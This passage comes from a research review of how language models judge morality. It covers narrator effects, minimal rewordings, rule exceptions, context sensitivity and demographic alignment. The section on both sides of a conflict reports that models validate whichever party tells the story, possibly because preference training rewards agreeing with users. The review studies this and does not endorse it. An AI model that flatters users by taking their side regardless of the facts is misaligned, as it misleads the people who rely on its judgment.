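The passenger can't know whether the woman handed the wallet in at the next stop, so a reader might reasonably withhold judgment. The owner doesn't know who took it or why. If the three accounts get different verdicts, that may be because they contain different facts.

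The owner's account also shows a shortcut that a model could learn. In the training data, "I" is always the person whose conduct is being judged. A model that has learned this as a rule will judge the owner's conduct, which involves no wrongdoing, and answer "not wrong".

A stricter experiment keeps all the facts the same and only changes the finder's account from first to third person: "She found a wallet on the bus with $40 in it. She was behind on her rent, so she kept it." But the finder is then no longer admitting the act herself, and some readers may be more lenient towards someone who confesses.

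### People's judgments and the model's errors

Suppose that a model's verdict changes when "I" becomes "she". This is an error only if people's verdicts don't change in the same way. Let *H*₁ and *H*₃ be the shares of people who call the act wrong when they read it in the first and third person, and let *M*₁ and *M*₃ be the model's predictions of those shares. The model's error changes by

(*M*₃ − *H*₃) − (*M*₁ − *H*₁) = (*M*₃ − *M*₁) − (*H*₃ − *H*₁).

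If 70% of people condemn the first-person version of a story and 80% condemn the third-person version, a model that predicts 70% for both is consistent but less accurate on the third-person version. Experiments that change the narrator therefore need to measure people's judgments of both versions as well as the model's predictions, but most measure only the predictions.

In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008), Nadelhoffer and Feltz found that people were more likely to call it permissible for a stranger to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, than to call it permissible for themselves. The actor's position can therefore matter to people, but the study doesn't give *H*₃ − *H*₁. Its participants judged acts they imagined doing, whereas a worker who labels "I kept the wallet" is judging an act someone else describes. The finding applies to these labels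 only to the extent that workers imagine themselves as the narrator.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Garcia and colleagues that compared people with language models and found the models especially sensitive to personal framing. If that finding holds, changing the narrator probably shifts models' judgments more than it should, at least in some cases.

### Retelling a story in the third person

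*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of narration. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum used in ETHICS, each in several ways. Four other models could then blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The researchers counted how often a rewrite changed a model's usual verdict.

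| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (the same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| First person, without the forum's own expressions | 21.3% |
| Third person, with the narrator as "the main person" | 27.3% |

The third-person version changed more than a quarter of the verdicts, and the first-person rewrite, which kept "I" and ended with "Am I at fault?", changed almost as many. Most of the instability therefore came from something other than grammatical person, perhaps the loss of the forum's familiar style. The third-person version changed six percentage points more of the verdicts than the first-person rewrite, and some of that difference may be due to the phrase "the main person", which people rarely use when telling stories.

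The two rewrites together changed 17.2% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 30.2% of Qwen 2.5's. Verdicts tended to shift from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one. The models' explanations of third-person verdicts also used more confident language, although nothing in the rewritten posts justified the added confidence.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts (of all kinds) and agreed that every one preserved the main conflict. But no one collected human verdicts on the new versions, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Suppose a model was right about 80% of the original posts and the correct verdicts stayed the same after rewriting. Its accuracy on the rewritten posts could be anywhere from 52.7%, if every changed verdict went from right to wrong, to 92.7%, if the model corrected all its mistakes and changed as few right verdicts as possible.

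*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) measured the accuracy of models' moral judgments after exposing them to a narrative. First-person narratives lowered accuracy more than third-person descriptions with the same meaning. This is a reason to worry about first-person material in a long prompt, but it is little evidence of how well a model judges the narrator.

### Both sides of the same conflict

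In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. They began with forum posts whose narrators had been judged not to be in the wrong by voters. GPT-4o selected the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote them from that person's side, which gave 1,591 pairs of original and rewritten posts. In one original post, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother says "you know nothing". In the rewritten post, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it.

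The researchers asked 11 models to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole), and counted the pairs in which a model gave "NTA" both times. On average, the models did this in 48% of pairs. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-5 at 22%.

If the original narrator should be cleared and the new one blamed, each of these pairs contains one error, so an average model got at least 24% of all its verdicts wrong. A low score is harder to interpret. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that blamed every narrator would score zero because the measure doesn't count pairs in which both are blamed.

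*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a model must make inconsistent moral judgments to side with both people in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues add that people would endorse only one side, whatever their norms. That seems right for people who have heard both accounts, but the models saw one at a time. A mother telling her own story can mention months of insults that her daughter left out. Many people who read only the mother's version might also side with her. Nobody collected verdicts from such readers, so we don't know how many of the models' second answers were errors.

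Another problem is that GPT-4o was told to turn "Am I the asshole?" into "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" In a post rewritten that way, answering "not the asshole" again would be consistent, because both verdicts clear the original narrator. The published example about the mother asks about the new narrator instead, so GPT-4o didn't always follow this instruction. It is unclear how many pairs the problem affects.

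In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) checked the rewriting and found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A substantial effect remained, but the 48% average is probably too high.

Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person. If models were absolving whoever says "I", the rate should have fallen a lot. It fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. So the pronoun explains little of the result. Changing it doesn't remove the excuses and omissions in a one-sided account, or any general reluctance the models have to blame people.

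That reluctance could come from how companies train chat models. Cheng and colleagues examined datasets of paired answers that developers use to teach models which replies people prefer, and found that the preferred replies validated the user more often. A classifier fine-tuned only on moral verdicts hasn't had this training, so the result may not apply to it.

### When "you" changes the question

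Some experiments keep the story the same and change the model's role in it. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports how favourably two models scored the narrator of a dilemma when the prompt cast them as an outsider, the narrator or the narrator's opponent. GPT-4o's average score was 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. LLaMA-4-Maverick's averages, in the same order, were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. People asked to take a side would presumably shift in the same direction, but the experiment had no human scores with which to measure the shift.

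*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports a related effect on emotional ratings. When the prompt began "Consider a person who" instead of "Imagine you are a person who", some models rated the same distressing situation as less unpleasant and less unfair. A few models accounted for most of the effect.

With "you" in the prompt, a model may also stop predicting other people's judgments and start making its own choice. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these tasks. Its scenarios are about a bystander, the kind of character that first-person collections tend to leave out. Someone witnesses a crime, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. Six models answered three questions about each case:

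- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

With the variations in wording, this made 1,296 prompts. On average, the models classified reporting as right in over 90% of cases and predicted that they would report the crime themselves in over 90%, but that people would do so in only about half. For instance, when a best friend had broken into a home to steal valuables, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it. The predicted rate of reporting fell as the relationship became closer and rose with the severity of the crime. West and colleagues (2023), whom the study cites, found the same pattern in research on human witnesses.

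A developer who wants to predict moral judgments could easily ask a model the wrong question. "Do people report it?" is about conduct, and people often fail to do what they think is right. "Do you report it?" gets the model's own choice. "Is it right to report it?" is closest, but it is about what is right rather than what most people would judge right.

The study includes a small human check that is hard to interpret. Four annotators decided whether each of 80 cases should be reported, which is a question about what is right, but the researchers compared their answers with the models' predictions of what people do. The two sets ranked the cases similarly (the rank correlation was above 0.90 for every model) but differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. If the annotators did judge what is right, their moral judgments may have varied with the relationship and the crime much more than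 the models' did. The sample is small, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

*ABHBench* addresses another gap, acts by machines. Li and colleagues built it from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids. In one dilemma, an android can get information that would protect people, but only by shooting another android. The researchers asked seven models to choose 118 times each, first as the android and then as outsiders reading about it. Gemma 3 27B chose to shoot 38.1% of the time as the android and 91.5% as an outsider. Two other models chose to shoot less often as outsiders than as the android. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 87.3% as the android to 50.0% as an outsider, and GLM-4.5V dropped from 77.1% to 24.6%. GPT-4.1 rarely chose to shoot in either role.

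The shifts are large and go in opposite directions, so no single correction for narration would work for all models. But the 118 answers all concern one dilemma, and they are the models' own choices, with no human judgments of an android that shoots to compare them with.

### From short items to long accounts

A model trained on short first-person items could be tested on long accounts or stories about other people. Published comparisons come close to this but don't isolate the effect of changing the narrator. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, GPT-4 was less accurate on the long ETHICS items than on the short ones. A change of narrator can't explain this drop, because the narrator is the person judged in both. GPT-4 also hadn't been fine-tuned on the short items.

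On the long stories, GPT-4 matched 80% of the verdicts that cleared the narrator but only 50% of those that blamed the narrator. This fits the leniency in Cheng and colleagues' results, though the sample was at most 50 stories. The stories' length and complexity probably matter too. Lourie and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty of *SCRUPLES* comes from following complicated narratives, because their models did considerably better on simplified situations.

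In the comic-strip experiment by Frazier and colleagues, the training sentences were already about other people, yet BERT still lost a good deal of accuracy on new stories. So when a model trained on first-person items does badly on a third-person dataset, much of the loss might have occurred even with third-person training items. COMETH also learned from scenarios about third parties, but its developers never trained a first-person version for comparison, so its results don't show how much the narrator matters.

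None of these experiments varied only the narrator in the training data. They show that narration can affect a model's output, but not that training on first-person examples causes this.

### Could pretraining make the restriction harmless?

There is good reason to think that a model fine-tuned only on first-person accounts could also judge accounts written in the third person. Before fine-tuning, a language model has read novels, court reports and news stories in which other people do wrong, as well as confessions and complaints. It has therefore had many chances to learn that "I kept the wallet" and "she kept the wallet" describe the same act. If fine-tuning mostly shows the model which question to answer, as the experiments on training-set size suggest, then first-person examples may work as well as any others. The small effect of changing the pronoun in *ELEPHANT* is also what we would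 expect if this is right.

However, the general-purpose models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment had the same kind of mixed pretraining, and the third-person version still changed more of their verdicts than the first-person rewrite did. Fine-tuning could add to the problem, because thousands of examples in which "I" is always the person being judged don't require a model to work out who did what.

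An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers would write, say, 10,000 scenarios in both first and third person and fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model. One copy would get every scenario in the first person. The other would get the same scenarios, with half of them, chosen at random, in the third person. Both would then take a test on new scenarios in both forms, with fresh human verdicts for each form in case people's judgments differ. If *A*(*x*, *y*) is the accuracy of the model trained on set *x* when tested on form *y*, the cost of the restriction is

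[*A*(mixed, third) − *A*(first, third)] − [*A*(mixed, first) − *A*(first, first)].

Subtracting the models' accuracy gap on first-person items from their gap on third-person items removes any general advantage of one training set over the other. Suppose the mixed model scores 90% on both forms, while the first-person model scores 91% on first-person items and 84% on third-person ones. The drop in third-person accuracy from training only on first-person accounts is then 6 − (−1), or 7 points. The researchers would need to repeat the training with several random seeds, and they should also include accounts told by the person who was wronged.

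A large model would probably lose little accuracy if "I" were simply changed to "she". Accounts told by the victim are harder. A model that judges "she kept the wallet" correctly could still fail on "somebody kept my wallet", because it may have learned to judge the narrator, who in this case is the wallet's owner.

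## Changing a few words so that the moral meaning changes

Changing "kept" to "returned" in "I kept the wallet" changes the act described, unlike changing "I" to "she". A moral judgment model has to detect edits that change the act. The main experiments on such edits began as a challenge to a well-known result.

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with people's on 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They showed the model 16 other scenarios, then asked it to rate each of the 464. Its ratings correlated 0.95 with people's average ratings. The researchers called this result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because a few obvious features settle most cases, such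 as an intentional act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where considerations conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

The researchers checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised the scenarios. But a model can benefit from having seen similar text, even if it never saw the exact scenarios. Many people online condemn parents who leave children in hot cars, so a model could rate that act correctly by picking up the usual tone of what they write.

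Predictions can also correlate highly with human ratings without being close to them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison by Matthew Grizzard and his team, who collected ratings of 60 situations from 940 people. The predictions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o correlated highly with those ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

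### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios and reworded each one slightly to change its meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him." They recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models got the same instructions and some solved examples, and rated each scenario ten times. The researchers told both the people and the models that surprising words were not errors.

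| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Fixed verdict that ignores the rewording | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

The last row is a benchmark calculated from the published averages. People rated 16 of the original acts between 2.40 and 3.40 and the other 14 between −3.49 and −1.96, with nothing in between. Imagine a predictor that gives one number to every act in the good group and a lower number to every act in the bad group. Its correlation with people's averages is

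*r* = √(variation between the groups / total variation) = √(245.9/250.0) = 0.99.

So the models' near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios show only that they can tell good acts from bad ones in clear cases. If the same predictor gives the reworded scenarios the same verdicts as the originals, its correlation is √(13.1/48.3), or 0.52. GPT-4o-mini did about as well, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. Llama and CENTAUR did somewhat better, but 30 scenarios are too few to be sure of the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 is about 0.36 to 0.81.

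People gave an average rating of 2.60 to working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. Changing "wrongfully" to "rightfully" lowered the average by 3.95 points, to −1.35. GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only from 3.86 to 3.81, so its error rose from 1.26 points to 5.16.

The average changes in the table ignore direction, and some of the models' changes went the wrong way. For example, people thought less of someone who stayed to help a colleague jump-start a car when it meant missing the start of their own wedding instead of a concert. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 0.88. A better measure compares the two changes pair by pair. Write Δ*H* for the change in people's average and Δ*M* for the change in the model's. The slope

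Σ Δ*M* × Δ*H* / Σ (Δ*H*)²

is 1 if the model moves as people do and 0 if its movements are unrelated to theirs. GPT-4o-mini's published ratings give a slope of 0.12, so it moved only about an eighth as far as it should have. Much of even that came from one pair, in which traps for stray cats became traps for rats.

Schröder and colleagues say these results support their claim that models generalise by wording and not by meaning. They cite related failures, such as models ignoring that a container was transparent when tested on working out what someone believes. Their account fits GPT-4o-mini well but fits Llama and CENTAUR less well, because those models' ratings moved more than half as far as people's on average. The correlation between original and reworded ratings was 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's difference from people was significant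 after correction for multiple comparisons. Schröder and colleagues did find a systematic difference when they predicted each reworded rating from the original one. For both models, separate lines for people and model fitted significantly better than a shared line.

### A model trained on ten million human choices

CENTAUR should have had an advantage, because its developers designed it to imitate people in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They present it as able to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

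The researchers scored CENTAUR by its average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better. For people who were not in its training data, CENTAUR scored 0.44 and plain Llama scored 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 56%. The researchers then tried experiments that differed from the training data.

| What was new | CENTAUR | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
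| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships in a game about finding treasure | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure: three options to explore instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

CENTAUR beat Llama each time, although the logic result may be weak. The logic questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers, so giving each answer equal probability would score 1.61. Binz and colleagues also report that CENTAUR predicted well in six other kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions.

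On the reworded scenarios, however, CENTAUR's correlation with people was 0.61 and Llama's was 0.64, so the fine-tuning brought no visible benefit. When spaceships become carpets, the model does well by ignoring the new words, because the problem stays the same even though nearly all the nouns change. But when "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully", it has to respond to the one word that changed. Many of CENTAUR's training experiments were about gambling, memory and learning, and also showed it the person's earlier choices. These would give it little practice at noticing a changed word in a moral scenario.

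The result is a counterexample to the claim about "any experiment", and it shows that a very large amount of human data may not help with a particular kind of change that the data doesn't cover. It doesn't show that CENTAUR is generally poor at predicting moral judgments.

### Were the reworded scenarios too strange?

Some of the rewordings describe very odd acts, such as closing the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in, or rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that people have no stable opinion about such acts, so a model has little to match. Three of these researchers had worked on the 2023 study.

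Researchers reworded 72 scenarios from the 2023 set, changing how much the act helped, how much it harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, provided the human ratings.

| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, reworded |
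| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini's correlation on reworded scenarios was 0.53 in the earlier experiment and 0.94 here. The prompts differed somewhat, but most of the gap in correlation must come from the scenarios. Averaged over the four models, the absolute error was 0.08 points higher on the reworded versions, which was not statistically significant.

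These correlations are more impressive the more often the rewording changed people's judgments. If most good acts stayed good and most bad acts stayed bad, a model that gave both versions the same verdict would again correlate highly with people's ratings. In Schröder and colleagues' set, the correlation between people's ratings of the two versions was 0.54. The main results of the 2026 paper don't include this figure for the new set, so the models' correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 on that set can't be compared with a fixed-verdict benchmark. The squared errors are more informative. GPT-5 and Qwen have the same correlation on the reworded scenarios, but GPT-5's squared error is nearly twice as large as Qwen's. GPT-5's typical error is about one point on the nine-point scale.

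Dillion and colleagues also asked people how confusing each scenario was, including the 60 from Schröder and colleagues' earlier experiment. The average rating was 2.70 for the 30 reworded scenarios from that experiment, 1.58 for the new rewordings and about 1.45 for each set of originals. People also disagreed more about the earlier rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.66 in their moral ratings, compared with 1.37 for the new ones. The earlier rewordings were clearly more confusing, but perhaps not very confusing, because the models answered the same question on a scale from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7, and if people used that scale too, 2.70 is still nearer the clear end.

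To find out how much this mattered, the researchers took each of the 30 pairs and subtracted the models' error on the original from their error on the reworded version. The average gap was 1.08 points. They then fitted

gap = *a* + *b* × (extra confusion) + *c* × (extra disagreement),

where *a* is the gap to expect from a rewording that is no more confusing and no more disputed than its original. With confusion alone in the equation, *a* was 0.63 and still statistically significant. With disagreement added, it was 0.44 and no longer significant.

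Confusion therefore seems to account for about 40% of the gap. The last step is much less convincing, because the 95% range for the final estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which is consistent with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original. With 30 pairs and two adjustments, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

It is also doubtful whether the analysis should adjust for disagreement at all. Disagreement makes people's average a less precise target, but only slightly. When Dillion and colleagues split their participants into two random halves, the halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points, which can't explain a gap of 1.08. People may also disagree about some reworded scenarios because those scenarios pose hard moral questions, in which case adjusting for disagreement removes the difficulty that the experiment was meant to measure. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge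 that their analysis can't rule this out. For example, people disagreed more about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners than about any other reworded scenario, even though the sentence is easy to understand.

The individual scenarios also suggest that strangeness doesn't explain everything. People's average rating moved from one side of neutral to the other on eight of the 30, while GPT-4o-mini's did so on none. Two of the eight are odd (the mosquito, and someone who "laid off" a squad of surrendering troops), but the other six are fairly ordinary.

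| Reworded act | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Running on the course during a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | 1.22 | −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.74 |
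| Always paying off debts before buying food for one's children | 2.56 | −0.32 | 3.81 |

In one scenario, a marathon runner took a shortcut. The reworded version removed the shortcut and described only running in a marathon, which is clearly allowed, but GPT-4o-mini condemned it as strongly as if the shortcut were still there. Failures like this are real, but six scenarios chosen because people changed their minds can't show how common they are.

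In the 2026 comparison, GPT-5 was more accurate on the reworded scenarios than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2024. GPT-5 was also much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing. Its predictions correlated 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Imbue, an AI company, saw similar progress with a different set of reworded moral scenarios. GPT-4 got most of them right but treated a spot one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose as a safe place to poke, although that is where the eye is. People made many mistakes on the same scenarios, often because they misread them.

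The newest model in either of the two main rewording experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do. Schröder and colleagues published all their ratings, and anyone could test a newer model on the same 30 pairs. But that model may have trained on the pairs and the discussion about them, so a fair test would need new rewordings that people find clear and that often reverse people's verdicts.

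### Breaking a rule for a good reason

A small change in circumstances often makes a wrong act acceptable. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) built a test called MoralExceptQA from 148 such cases. In each case, the model must judge whether someone may break one of three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't jump into the pool with a big splash ("cannonballing") at a summer camp. The researchers invented the third rule for the test, so a model's training text could not have included people's opinions about it.

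Only 4.7% of people thought that someone whose flight leaves in three hours may skip the line, while 88% thought that a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may. In the property cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property. 3.3% accepted Hank breaking all the windows for $100, but 87% accepted him painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son. In the pool cases, people's judgments depend on the camp's reason for the rule. If the rule protects children's artwork from water, most people don't excuse a child who jumps in quietly but makes a big splash.

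The models had to predict the majority's answer. Always answering "no" would have been correct 60.8% of the time. Delphi was correct 61.3% of the time, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, 64.4%. Nearly all of both models' mistakes came from applying the rule when people would allow an exception. Of InstructGPT's explanations for its answers, 79% cited the rule without mentioning the special circumstances.

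Jin and colleagues improved on this by first asking InstructGPT a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether this breach defeats that purpose, and who gains or loses. Accuracy rose only to 66.1%. With 148 cases, the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality is 11 points, so none of these scores is reliably different from always answering "no". But the F1 score rose from 53.9 to 64.5, and the errors became more balanced, with about two-thirds coming from following the rule too strictly, instead of almost all.

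Delphi's result is surprising because it had done well when Jiang and colleagues added context to simple acts. Both tests change the circumstances of an act, but MoralExceptQA varies a single rule dozens of times, and the moral importance of the words that differ between cases is less obvious. For example, a three-hour wait for a flight and an urgent need for sugar are both reasons to hurry, and the model has to judge which is strong enough to justify breaking the rule.

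Jin and colleagues also tested whether InstructGPT's answers depended only on wording. They checked whether the model gave more similar answers to pairs of cases with more similar text. The correlation was 0.90 for cases about a bathroom line but 0.19 overall. So wording alone doesn't explain the model's answers, although it may largely determine them within some groups of nearly identical cases. All these models are from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

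### Adding a reason to a dilemma

A more recent paper, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), tests newer models on variations of dilemmas written by Scherrer and colleagues, in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, leaving most of the text intact, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. One spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly describes the victims' suffering, and a third makes the victims close to the person deciding, so that "hostages" becomes "your family". The final set has 302 dilemmas and 585 variations.

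Sauter and Schirmer asked 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose an action 60 times per version, with varied question formats and answer orders. They measured

shift = (probability of breaking the rule with the added context) − (probability without it).

Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were similar in size, averaging 12.2 points when the victims were close to the decider, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the consequences were explicit. Most models responded most strongly to explicit consequences, which shifted people's answers least.

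So these models don't underreact on average, unlike GPT-4o-mini with the reworded scenarios. This is probably because each variation adds a consideration in plain words, while Schröder and colleagues often reversed the meaning of a sentence with a word or two. However, the average doesn't show whether a model changes its answer in the same dilemmas as people do.

Sauter and Schirmer also tested how changes in wording shift moral judgments. They found that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether its answers would shift as people's did. They sorted answers into three groups (break the rule, keep it, unclear). OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched people on only 7 of the 20 original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated 0.61 with people's when the variation described suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 10 originals, but its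 shifts correlated only 0.20 with people's for variations about suffering and 0.09 for variations about closeness.

These correlations are imprecise. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be about 0.45 to differ reliably from zero, and most of the published ones are smaller. The human shifts are uncertain too. If the 132 people were divided evenly among the four versions, about 33 judged each one, and the standard error of the shift on a single dilemma could be as large as 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Such noise makes even a good model look poorly matched. The models were also choosing what they would do themselves, not predicting what people would say. The study therefore can't rank the models, but it does give good reason not to assume that a model is sensitive to context because it agrees with people on the original cases.

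Models can also respond to changes that don't affect people's judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found this with unrelated material, and *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found it with emotional wording. Positive emotions raised models' ratings of everyday acts by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. When the ratings were converted to binary verdicts, up to 20% reversed. People who judged the same material showed no systematic shift. More capable models were less affected.

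Emotional wording is sometimes relevant. People responded to vivid suffering in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, where breaking the rule would have relieved it. A model has to work out whether an emotional detail is relevant to the act, just as it does with "rightfully". This is fairly easy in most of these tests because the scenarios are short and contain little else. In a long email thread, the word that reverses the verdict might appear only once, in a message about something else.

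## Surveys of other populations, and whether confidence warns of error

The two main rewording experiments compared models with the average rating of a group of Americans. A model can match such an average and still be wrong about many of the people in the group. Suppose that 80% of a population rates "I moved abroad although my parents asked me to stay" at 2 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, and the other 20% rates it at −2 on average. The overall average is 1.2, so a model that predicts 1.2 matches the population's average exactly but is 3.2 points off the smaller group's average.

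Individuals are harder still. If *m* is the model's prediction, μ the population's average and σ the standard deviation of people's ratings, the expected squared error for a randomly chosen person is

(*m* − μ)² + σ².

In the American ratings that Dillion and colleagues collected for their 2026 paper, σ averaged about 1.35 points. Qwen-3-32B, the most accurate of the four models they tested, had a mean squared error of 0.57 when predicting average ratings. Its typical error when predicting one person's rating would therefore be at least √(0.57 + 1.81), or about 1.5 points. Most of that error would remain even if the model predicted every average perfectly.

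### Who supplies the labels

Often little is known about the people who labelled a model's training data. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an analysis of Delphi, found no demographic information for the workers who labelled ETHICS and SCRUPLES, though it gives demographic figures for two of Delphi's other sources.

| Dataset | White | Under 40 | Some college education | Middle class |
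| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry | 89% | 66% | 80% | 47% |
| Moral Stories | 77% | 56% | 89% | 44% |

A label that appears to give society's judgment may be the opinion of only one person in the United States. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 "rules of thumb". A worker read a short situation, often the title of a Reddit post, and wrote down rules that it brought to mind, such as "It's mean to squash someone's dreams". Usually a different worker then recorded how good or bad the act was according to the rule. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) reports that this worker had to transcribe the rule's judgment, not give a personal one, and could express disagreement only by estimating how many people would accept the rule. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* explains that Delphi learned from the transcribed judgments.

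In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules. A total of 100 annotators had assessed the rules, with 50 assessing each one. The study compared the models' answers with the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29. Eight came closest to annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000.

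Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align best with younger, wealthier adults, but the evidence for this is thin. With 100 annotators, some groups were probably tiny, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One group could therefore easily come out closest by luck. The annotators were also guessing what other people think, so the study doesn't show whose own moral opinions the models match.

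Collecting more answers for each item can reveal disagreement that a single label omits. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers and asked 25 people about each. It classed the 29 dilemmas on which 40–60% of people said yes as "ambiguous", then scored models on whether their answers of yes, no or ambiguous matched people's. GPT-4 did best, with 41.9% agreement, but always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%. These models are now old. Even with 25 answers, a dilemma that divides the population exactly in half has a 23% chance of landing outside the 40–60% band.

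### Family values in 32 countries

Dillion and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on other populations. They had GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B predict the average answer in each of 32 countries to 38 questions about values from the International Social Survey Programme's 2022 survey on family and gender roles. The survey went to a nationally representative sample of at least 1,000 adults in each country. Their main analysis covers the 36 questions with fixed answer options, and they treated the other two, which ask for a number (such as the ideal number of children), as exploratory. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, but this was the fifth survey in its series, and the training data may have included material about earlier ones.

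Across 1,151 country-question pairs, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama's correlated 0.50. Accuracy varied a good deal between countries.

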